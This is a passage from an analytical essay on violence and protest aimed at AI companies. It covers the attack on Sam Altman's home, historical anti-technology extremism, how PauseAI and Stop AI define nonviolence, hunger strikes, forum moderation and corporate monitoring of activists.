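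None of the dead worked at an AI company, and no known motive involves slowing AI down. Lind was in a dispute with his tenants over rent, and prosecutors say his killer wanted to silence a witness. Maland was killed during a traffic stop. The case therefore doesn't support the claim that fear of extinction leads people to attack AI developers.

Ozy Brennan, a writer in the rationalist community, interviewed former members of several of its troubled groups for *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* (2025) and emphasized the groups' isolation. Members lived and worked together, lost touch with outsiders who might have corrected them, and spent long hours analyzing one another's minds. Believing that the world's fate depended on them made the pressure worse. On this account, apocalyptic stakes are dangerous mainly inside a closed group where nobody can challenge what the leaders infer from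 them, which is a much narrower danger than one posed by public warnings such as books and protest signs.

### Earlier attacks on technology

Violence against technology is far older than fear of superintelligence. Mauro Lubrano, a lecturer in international relations at the University of Bath, studies anti-technology extremism, the use or advocacy of violence to destroy or halt modern technology. In *Stop the Machines* (2025), he divides fears of technology into three kinds: material fears about jobs and income, ontological fears about people's ties to nature and to each other, and existential fears about humanity's survival.

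The Luddites, skilled English textile workers who broke machines from 1811, mainly feared for their livelihoods, because mill owners were using the machines to cut wages and replace skilled labor. Their campaign shows that a new technology can provoke organized violence without anyone predicting the end of the world, but we can't learn from it how much such a prediction would add to the risk of violence.

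Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, killed three people and injured 23 between 1978 and 1996. He wanted to bring down industrial society because he thought it destroyed human freedom. The political theorist Sean Fleming traced many of Kaczynski's ideas to respectable authors, including Jacques Ellul, a Christian critic of technology who rejected violence. So a peaceful writer's argument can end up in a bomber's manifesto. But Kaczynski also had personal grievances, and Ellul's many other readers didn't send bombs, so even this well-documented case can't show that reading Ellul made him violent.

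The attacks in Mexico are closer to the present debate. In 2011 a group called Individualists Tending Towards the Wild sent a parcel bomb to a university campus near Mexico City, injuring two professors. The group's stated reasons included "gray goo", a scenario in which self-replicating nanomachines consume all life on Earth. The engineer Eric Drexler had popularized that scenario in 1986 in a book that was largely hopeful about nanotechnology. *War Against Technology* (Lubrano, 2026) also attributes the killing of a nanotechnology scientist in 2011 to the group. The group's own claims call for some caution, since HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* reports that it falsely took credit for several murders in the United States.

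In this case, violent people did use a scientific warning of extinction, but gray goo was one more reason to attack a technology they already wanted to destroy. They also believed that wild nature was at war with civilization, and the group later declared that no citizen was innocent.

Lubrano identifies four traits of anti-technology extremism: seeing all technology as a single oppressive machine, wanting to protect nature and humanity from it, expecting an apocalypse, and fighting without leaders to hasten the collapse of industrial society. The AI safety movement shares the fear of catastrophe and the wish to protect humanity. It mostly rejects the rest, and many of its members are enthusiastic about other technologies. The extremists Lubrano describes have also given up on regulation, while PauseAI and Yudkowsky are asking for it.

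### The recent record

Most of the recent attacks on AI infrastructure had little to do with superintelligence. In November 2025 anarchists set fire to the construction site of an AI datacenter in Meudon, France, accusing its operator of complicity in mass surveillance and genocide. In January 2026 the Vulkangruppe, a German anarchist network, claimed an attack on power cables that cut electricity to 45,000 homes in Berlin. It objected to fossil fuels and to the energy that datacenters consume. Lubrano thinks attackers with different motives are converging on similar targets rather than coordinating a campaign.

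The shooting in Indianapolis is harder to classify. On April 6, 2026, four days before the firebombing in San Francisco, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councillor who had backed a datacenter in his district. Neither Gibson nor his son was hurt. A note under the doormat read "No data centers". In *To Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence, Strengthen Democracy*, Abrams (2026) called the note the only immediate sign of a motive. A week after the shooting, police had not shared details of a suspect.

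The note shows what the shooter opposed, but not why. Residents usually object to datacenters because of noise, electricity bills and water use. Some people oppose them for fear of superintelligence, and others for fear of losing their jobs. Nothing in the public account connects the shooting to fears of extinction, so it isn't evidence that warnings of extinction cause violence. It does count against the idea that only such warnings can. Many of Gibson's constituents opposed the project loudly and peacefully. *After attacks on Sam Altman’s home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that in a town near St. Louis, voters angry about another datacenter removed every incumbent on the ballot.

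A count of anti-AI violence can easily grow to include incidents that don't belong in it, such as the second reported attack on Altman's home, which has no known motive. Two days after the firebombing, two people in their twenties allegedly fired at the house from a car. Quiroz-Gutierrez listed this as an attack on Altman's home but said it was unclear whether the two had targeted him. OpenAI said the shooting near his property was unrelated.

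Threats are more common than attacks, and many concern local disputes. The Bridging Divides Initiative, a research group at Princeton University, counted at least six cases of threats or harassment against local officials over AI policy or datacenters in a year. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, found that most of the violent rhetoric it surveyed threatened datacenters themselves. In its 2025 briefing, one of the most common themes in hostile online discussions was a fear about work, expressed in calls to destroy datacenters before they destroyed people's livelihoods.

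For scale, ISD, which studies extremism, recorded 39 attacks and 35 disrupted plots in the United States in 2025 across all extremist and grievance-based causes. The attacks killed 50 people. Neither the firebombing of Altman's home nor the Indianapolis shooting injured anyone.

Researchers have begun to study anti-AI violence as a category. McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), an October analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), draws on both the record of anti-AI violence and the history of how new terrorist causes emerge. A cause lasts only if other people take it up, so the analysis covers more than whether one attacker feared AI. GNET's *Anti-Technology Narratives That May Lead to Violence Spread Online* (2026), published in November, uses selected examples to argue that social media content can draw people toward anti-technology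 violence or into other extremist movements. Selected examples can show that this is possible, but they can't be used to estimate how many people it happens to.

### Critics as a security threat

American security agencies have started to track "anti-tech extremism", and some of the threats they cite are serious. SOFX reports that a regional intelligence center in Virginia warned that anti-government extremists had begun planning attacks on datacenters and other infrastructure. But the label can also be applied to peaceful critics. According to Gadget Review's *Why the FBI Now Sees “AI Criticism” as Domestic Terrorism*, police intelligence reports mentioned the nonprofit news organization More Perfect Union only because it had covered a datacenter's effects on a community in Georgia.

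HSToday's *The Three-Vector Problem in Counterterrorism and Targeted Violence Prevention* proposes the more useful threshold of becoming concerned when opposition to a policy turns into hostility toward particular people or places. By that standard, publishing an executive's home address with a call to punish him is a warning sign, but predicting that AI will cause extinction is not.

Lubrano thinks that treating peaceful critics as threats could make violence more likely. In *A Silent Escalation* (2026), he argues that it strengthens the most radical voices, who already say that technology serves surveillance and repression. According to AlterNet, he told reporters that governments had a chance to avoid the mistakes they made with other forms of extremism, but that "we're not off to a great start."

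### How much a few cases can show

The attack on Altman's home is the only attack in this record with a documented link to fear of extinction, and even that link has several possible explanations. The warnings may have given Moreno-Gama an intention he would never otherwise have had. They may instead have directed an existing anger or illness toward a new target, or given him a way to explain something he already wanted to do. The document attributed to him is consistent with all three. His lawyer says he was in acute psychosis, but the warnings could still have influenced him, since delusions often draw on ideas a person has already come across.

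A case unrelated to AI may also have influenced Moreno-Gama. Lubrano reports that months earlier, he had suggested in a podcast interview "Luigi'ing" technology executives, a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare in 2024. If the report is right, AI warnings may have given Moreno-Gama a reason to choose Altman, while the Mangione case gave him a model for attacking a chief executive.

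GNET cites a survey of American adults that found a "robust association" between fear of technology and support for political violence. That is some evidence for Weiss-Blatt's concern, but fear of technology includes fears about jobs and surveillance, and distrust of institutions could cause both the fear and the support for violence. Most people who express such support never attack anyone.

Better evidence would come from a study that tracked how often people who took the warnings seriously turned to violence, compared with similar people who had never heard them. Attacks are so rare that the study would need an enormous sample. Researchers have yet to finish even the simpler task of counting attacks. Lubrano says there is no comprehensive database of anti-technology attacks, and that existing databases often file them under anarchism, environmentalism or the far right.

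## What counts as nonviolence and how groups enforce it

Campaign groups have to decide what their members may do without waiting for better statistics. PauseAI and Stop AI both forbid violence, but they disagree about which actions are acceptable, which is why they are separate groups.

### Two definitions

PauseAI counts damage to property as violence. It requires members to obey the law, which also rules out a good deal of peaceful conduct. PauseAI US set out its rules in a statement that circulated alongside WIRED's report on the OpenAI lockdown. Its volunteers sign an agreement to stay nonviolent and lawful. Organizers consult the authorities and the site's security staff before a protest, and one volunteer is responsible for keeping the sidewalk clear.

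Stop AI draws on Gene Sharp, an American political scientist who catalogued 198 methods of nonviolent action in 1973. Sharp defined violence as injuring or killing people, or threatening to. An act could therefore break the law and disrupt other people's work without being violent, and his catalogue includes sit-ins, obstruction and hunger strikes. By this standard, Stop AI's members are nonviolent when they block an entrance and wait for the police.

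While they were still involved with PauseAI, Kirchner and Reichstadter wanted to chain themselves to OpenAI's doors. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, said in Fortune's profile of the two groups, *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026). Her organization ran a lawful protest with Kirchner in February 2024, before Stop AI existed.

A sit-in inside a company's office becomes trespass once the owner tells people to leave, so PauseAI forbids it, while Stop AI accepts it. The groups split the same way on chaining doors shut, which is more dangerous because people inside may need that exit in a fire. A hunger strike on a public sidewalk usually breaks no law and physically harms only the striker, so neither group's definition of nonviolence excludes it.

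PauseAI's definition of violence includes destroying a server. Sharp's may not include it if nobody gets hurt, but he advised movements against sabotage because it requires secrecy and can accidentally injure people. A threat to hurt someone is violence under both definitions, even if the person making it doesn't intend to carry it out.

### Blockades and prosecutions

Stop AI's best-documented blockade took place on February 22, 2025. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, protesters chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's offices and sat down in front of it. Police told them they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and officers cited them and cut the chain. Moving would not have limited their speech, but it would have ended the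 disruption the blockade was meant to cause.

Wynd Kaufmyn, the organizer who later took Hall to the hospital, became the first Stop AI member to stand trial in San Francisco. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that her lawyer planned to argue necessity, a defense that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. Her lawyer had also subpoenaed Altman, but the court quashed the subpoena.

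The jury convicted Kaufmyn of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to do so, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. She went to jail on August 14, 2026, and IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) describes her as probably the first person jailed for an anti-AI protest. It gives her term as seven days, while Human Rights Research's *AI Safety Protester Jailed* reports a 14-day sentence. Both could be right, because California gives county jail inmates credits that can halve a short sentence.

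The necessity defense resembles the argument for violence, since both justify a crime as a way to prevent a catastrophe. But police can cut a chain off a door, so the protester does little harm if she is wrong about AI. Kaufmyn also acted openly and told Gazetteer SF that she was "willing to accept the consequences." Unlike an assassin, she let a court decide whether she was justified.

Her conviction didn't deter others. Thirteen students occupied OpenAI's Washington office for about two hours on August 10 before being hauled out (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people demonstrated outside its San Francisco headquarters. Police handcuffed at least four people, including Reichstadter, for blocking the front doors (Pho, 2026, *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during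 IPO day*).

### Hunger strikes

Reichstadter began his hunger strike outside Anthropic on September 1, 2025, taking only water, vitamins and electrolytes. The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London* lists his demands: that Anthropic stop endangering lives, that it use its resources to help halt the AI race through international negotiations, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explain what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. Amodei didn't respond. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, saying his body was starting to shut down.

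Michaël Trazzi, a filmmaker and former AI researcher, started a hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices a few days after Reichstadter began his. In *Hunger strike 2 this time in front of DeepMind*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asked the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that it would halt frontier development if every other major company agreed to. This was a much smaller request than Reichstadter's, since DeepMind would have to stop only if its competitors did too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week, when he fainted and two doctors advised him to eat. Denys Sheremet, who had joined him, continued.

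Many people who shared the strikers' fears disliked the tactic. One critic argued that a hunger strike can work either by forcing a company to give in or by attracting attention, and that this one would do neither. The critic thought the strikers would impress only people who already agreed with them, and that others might copy them to win the same admiration. Another critic wanted the movement to presume that anyone willing to risk their life for it had miscalculated, especially if people with the same values thought so. A defender had reviewed research on large nonviolent protests and was about 90% confident that they work, but admitted that hunger strikes might be too different for the evidence to apply.

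The critics were right that the companies wouldn't give in, but too pessimistic about publicity. Morgan found that several national outlets covered the strikes. The worry about imitation is harder to dismiss, since Reichstadter's strike directly inspired Trazzi's and a third strike began outside Anthropic on November 23, 2026.

The new striker, 22-year-old Elliot Callender, wants Anthropic to stop working on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Davis (2026) reports in *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* that he has also asked the company to stop training AI and to spend at least 80% of its cash and revenue lobbying for a treaty. TechSpot's *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) reports that meeting any one of eight conditions would end the strike.

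Callender said it would be "bad press for Anthropic" if his hunger strike had to last 40 days or more, and Ferreira (2026), in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ*, reported that he might target OpenAI next. December 2 was his tenth day. Forty days would be extremely dangerous. The ten Irish republican prisoners who starved themselves to death in 1981 died after 46 to 73 days. A hunger strike threatens nobody but the striker, but it pressures a company with the prospect of a death, and a movement worried about desperate members has reason to worry about the striker too.

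### An outlet or a first step

Supporters of protest argue that it gives frightened people something useful to do. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) warned that without organized, peaceful movements there would be "isolated, desperate individuals acting alone", with nobody to urge restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Fortune that nonviolent organizing mattered more after the attack because it would "give people something other than violence to do".

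PauseAI's argument supports lawful protest, but it doesn't show that people also need blockades. The case for blockades is that some people find marches and petitions inadequate to an emergency. If a group offers them nothing stronger, they may leave to find it elsewhere, as Stop AI's founders did. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) notes a gap between the urgency AI safety advocates express and their openness to drastic measures. Civil disobedience lets people act on that urgency under rules that forbid hurting anyone.

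The opposing worry is that escalation has no natural stopping point. *The case for civil disobedience for the AI movement* describes how campaigns progress from researchers raising the alarm, to demonstrations when nobody listens, to direct action when demonstrations fail. Its examples of direct action include sit-ins, blockades and hacktivism, and it also mentions targeting property that causes harm. If the failure of each tactic justifies a stronger one, a failed blockade could seem to justify sabotage. Kirchner had helped organize blockades before he allegedly said that nonviolence wasn't working.

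But Reichstadter had taken up civil disobedience by 2022, and after years of arrests and two hunger strikes, nobody has accused him of attacking anyone. PauseAI says Moreno-Gama attended none of its events, so disruptive protest can't have contributed to his radicalization unless he took part in some elsewhere. A few people's histories can't settle which effect is larger. A group can, however, ban violence whether or not its campaigns succeed, so that nobody can treat a failed campaign as permission to use it.

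### The radical flank effect

A movement's more extreme wing can also raise or lower public support for its moderates, which social scientists call the radical flank effect. A group that blocks roads might make a group that writes letters look reasonable, or it might discredit both.

*Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg, describes two online experiments in which 2,772 participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement and another faction in the same movement. When the other faction used radical tactics, such as destroying property, support for the moderates rose, although their description stayed the same. The moderates seemed less radical by comparison. A radical agenda without radical tactics didn't have this effect.

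Markus Ostarek and colleagues found a similar pattern outside the laboratory in a 2024 article in Nature Sustainability. They surveyed about 1,400 people in Britain before and after Just Stop Oil, a climate group, disrupted the M25 motorway around London for a week in 2022. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group. Overall support for Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%. The study had no comparison group that missed the protests, so other news could have caused some of this small change.

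Cathy Rogers, one of Ostarek's coauthors, recommended "strategic and tactical diversity" to the AI safety movement in Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* Her evidence gives some support to having both a PauseAI and a Stop AI, but much less to tolerating violence. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared roughly a hundred nonviolent campaigns against governments and occupiers, some of which had an armed wing fighting alongside them. The armed wings had no consistent effect on whether the campaigns won but tended to reduce participation.

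The moderates in the experiments also benefited from a contrast that participants could easily see. PauseAI and Stop AI have similar names and a shared history, and online commentators called Moreno-Gama a "PauseAI activist", although PauseAI says he never had a role there. If the public can't tell the groups apart, people may blame the moderates instead of seeing them more favorably.

### Vetting, moderation and bans

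PauseAI US checks signs at its protests and rejects any that someone could read as suggesting violence, including those with pictures of blood. It also bans figurative language that could be mistaken for a threat. These rules catch careless members and keep menacing images away from people who might take them literally, but they can't reveal what anyone privately intends. A written promise of nonviolence is also limited, because a person can sign it sincerely and later change their mind. Kirchner had protested under PauseAI US's rules and often committed himself to nonviolence in public.

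Vetting also misses people who never volunteer. Elmore said Moreno-Gama hadn't got far enough into her organization's onboarding to have any official role. Forum moderators are the only people in the movement known to have had a chance to notice him.

PauseAI's moderators judged one of his 34 messages ambiguous and warned him. Goldman quotes a post of his from December 3, 2025, possibly the same one: "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Many campaigners might write the same sentence to get people to a march, though it looks ominous after the attack.

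On Stop AI's forum, Moreno-Gama introduced himself and asked, "Will speaking about violence get me banned?" The group says he stopped posting after someone answered with a firm yes, several months before the attack. The answer upheld the rule, but the question was unusual for a newcomer, and a moderator could also have asked him privately why he wanted to know. He might have lied or not replied, but he might also have said something that justified calling the police, or talked to someone who could argue with him.

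Stop AI knew about the question and PauseAI knew about the ambiguous message. Anyone who knew about both would have had more reason for concern than either group did. But the groups would have to exchange the names of people who had broken no rule, and most of those people would be harmless. Suppose 50 members of a 5,000-member forum write something a moderator can't interpret, and one of them is planning an attack. Reporting all 50 to the police would put 49 innocent people under suspicion along with the attacker.

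A single warning before a ban is reasonable for an ambiguous remark, because it corrects careless members without driving them away, but it would be too lenient for an explicit threat. Moderators may also treat the warning as the end of the matter. It is more useful if someone records it, talks to the member and checks their later posts.

PauseAI banned Moreno-Gama only after the attack. An earlier ban would have protected other members from anything he said later and made the group's position clear, but it would not have stopped him from traveling to San Francisco. It might even have left him with fewer people urging restraint, which PauseAI itself considers dangerous. Bans reliably protect a forum, but they may make the risk to everyone else harder to see without reducing it.

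Banning a member can also destroy evidence. A PauseAI moderator began deleting a banned member's messages, as the group usually does, but stopped when colleagues realized that investigators might need them. Groups can avoid this by saving a banned member's posts before removing them.

### Expulsion, warnings and support

Stop AI had already refused Kirchner its money, and when it expelled him he also lost the right to use its name, but it didn't cut him off completely. The group said in a public statement that members met him later on the day of the alleged assault, that he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge it publicly, and that they were in contact until the evening before he vanished. They didn't think he posed an immediate threat. They may have been right, since nobody has reported any attack by him, but the case also shows that a group can quickly lose track of someone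 it believes it is watching.

Stop AI ended its statement by telling Kirchner that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he hadn't "crossed a line you can't come back from." One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought this far too forgiving and wrote that Kirchner's time working on AI in any capacity had to be over. Another replied that Stop AI presumably meant he hadn't harmed anyone yet, although the group had accused him of assaulting a member in the same statement. A person who believes his old life is finished has less reason to hold back, so the message could have helped him. But OpenAI's employees, who had spent a day afraid of him, had reason to want a clearer break. The group could have ruled out his return to activism and still asked him to come home.

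Expulsion is even weaker in a movement that people can rejoin by showing up. Elmore removed the people who then founded Stop AI, a group with looser rules. Stop AI says it removed Reichstadter in 2025, but Gazetteer SF found him speaking at the group's press conference for Kaufmyn's trial and described him as a current affiliate.

Warning the police and likely targets works even when a group has lost all influence over the person. Stop AI's warning gave companies a chance to protect their staff. But details change as they pass from one person to another. On the day of the lockdown, a police scanner recording included an allegation that Kirchner might have bought weapons, although Stop AI said it hadn't believed he had a weapon or the means to get one. A careful member reports what they saw separately from what they fear. People may also confide less in friends who might call the police, so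 groups need to say in advance what they will report.

Changing the message could reach people no organizer has met. After Kirchner disappeared, Remmelt Ellen, who advises Stop AI, told activists to stop saying that AGI might kill everyone by 2027. Kaufmyn told Morgan that the group wanted to be honest about the stakes without being "all doom", and it now also talks about surveillance and lost jobs. At a vigil in late 2025, members prayed for the people who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* rejects the label "doomer", rules out personal attacks as unethical and insists that a pause is achievable.

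Hope is a good safeguard against violence if it is honest. Someone who thinks extinction is likely shouldn't pretend otherwise, but they can still believe that lawful action could succeed, which gives them more to lose by abandoning it. The groups don't control everything their allies say. At Stop AI's press conference before the trial, David Krueger urged people to take nonviolent direct action and said that AI companies had "put a gun to all of our heads". The metaphor undercuts his advice, because most people think they may use force against someone holding a gun to their head.

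Supporting distressed members addresses the person rather than the message. Members of Extinction Rebellion, a climate group, have been mentoring Stop AI in what they call "regenerative culture", which tries to sustain activists through mutual care. Such support would help people who are exhausted or frightened. Most of them will never be violent, and helping them is worthwhile for their own sake. But it works only if they accept help. Kaufmyn saw that Kirchner was struggling and wanted to help him, but she found him guarded. Support also can't reach someone who has only posted on a forum, so the "ongoing effort" that Covarrubias of Kairos called for would need to include moderators as well as friends.

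### When companies watch activists

AI companies have built their own safeguards. In September 2026, the reporter Boguslaw wrote in The American Prospect that Anthropic was building an extensive system to monitor activists who oppose rapid AI development. A job posting for an intelligence specialist listed "activism" among the threats to track, alongside terrorism and crime. In a podcast interview, an Anthropic security manager described learning from Samdesk, a risk detection company, that organizers had moved a protest forward, which allowed staff to bring an executive into a hotel through a service entrance.

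Boguslaw called the approach "pre-crime", a science fiction term that Anthropic did not use. The company didn't answer his request for comment, but it had told The Wall Street Journal in July that it followed "concerning behavior over time through a person-of-interest process" to catch escalation early. The Journal reported that Anthropic was already tracking several of the people involved in incidents it reported to police. This suggests the company sometimes tracks the right people, but the accuracy of its tracking also depends on how many others it tracked who never did anything.

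In one case, Anthropic told police that a user had told its chatbot, Claude, that he had bought a rifle and had Amodei "in his sights". The user later said he had been joking, and police did not arrest him. Anthropic had good reason to report an apparent threat against a named person. But it then declined to give officers the messages, citing its policy, which made it harder for them to judge how serious he was. Eric Goldman, a law professor quoted in Common Dreams' *Anthropic Building a 'Pre-Crime' System to Surveil Anti-AI Dissenters, Investigation Shows* (2026), sympathized with companies that could face liability if they stayed silent. But he expected that as they became more hated, they would feel pressure to report people who shouldn't be targets.

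Knowing when a protest will start is ordinary security, and steering an executive around it doesn't stop anyone from speaking. But keeping files on people because they protest could frighten peaceful critics away from the lawful activity that PauseAI offers as an alternative to violence. A company can reduce that risk by opening a file only when someone threatens or plans harm, and deleting it if the concern proves unfounded.

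Companies that monitor activists broadly could also lose an important source of warnings. In November 2025, activists warned companies about one of their own group's founders. An activist who expects a company to keep files on ordinary protesters has less reason to give it a friend's name.
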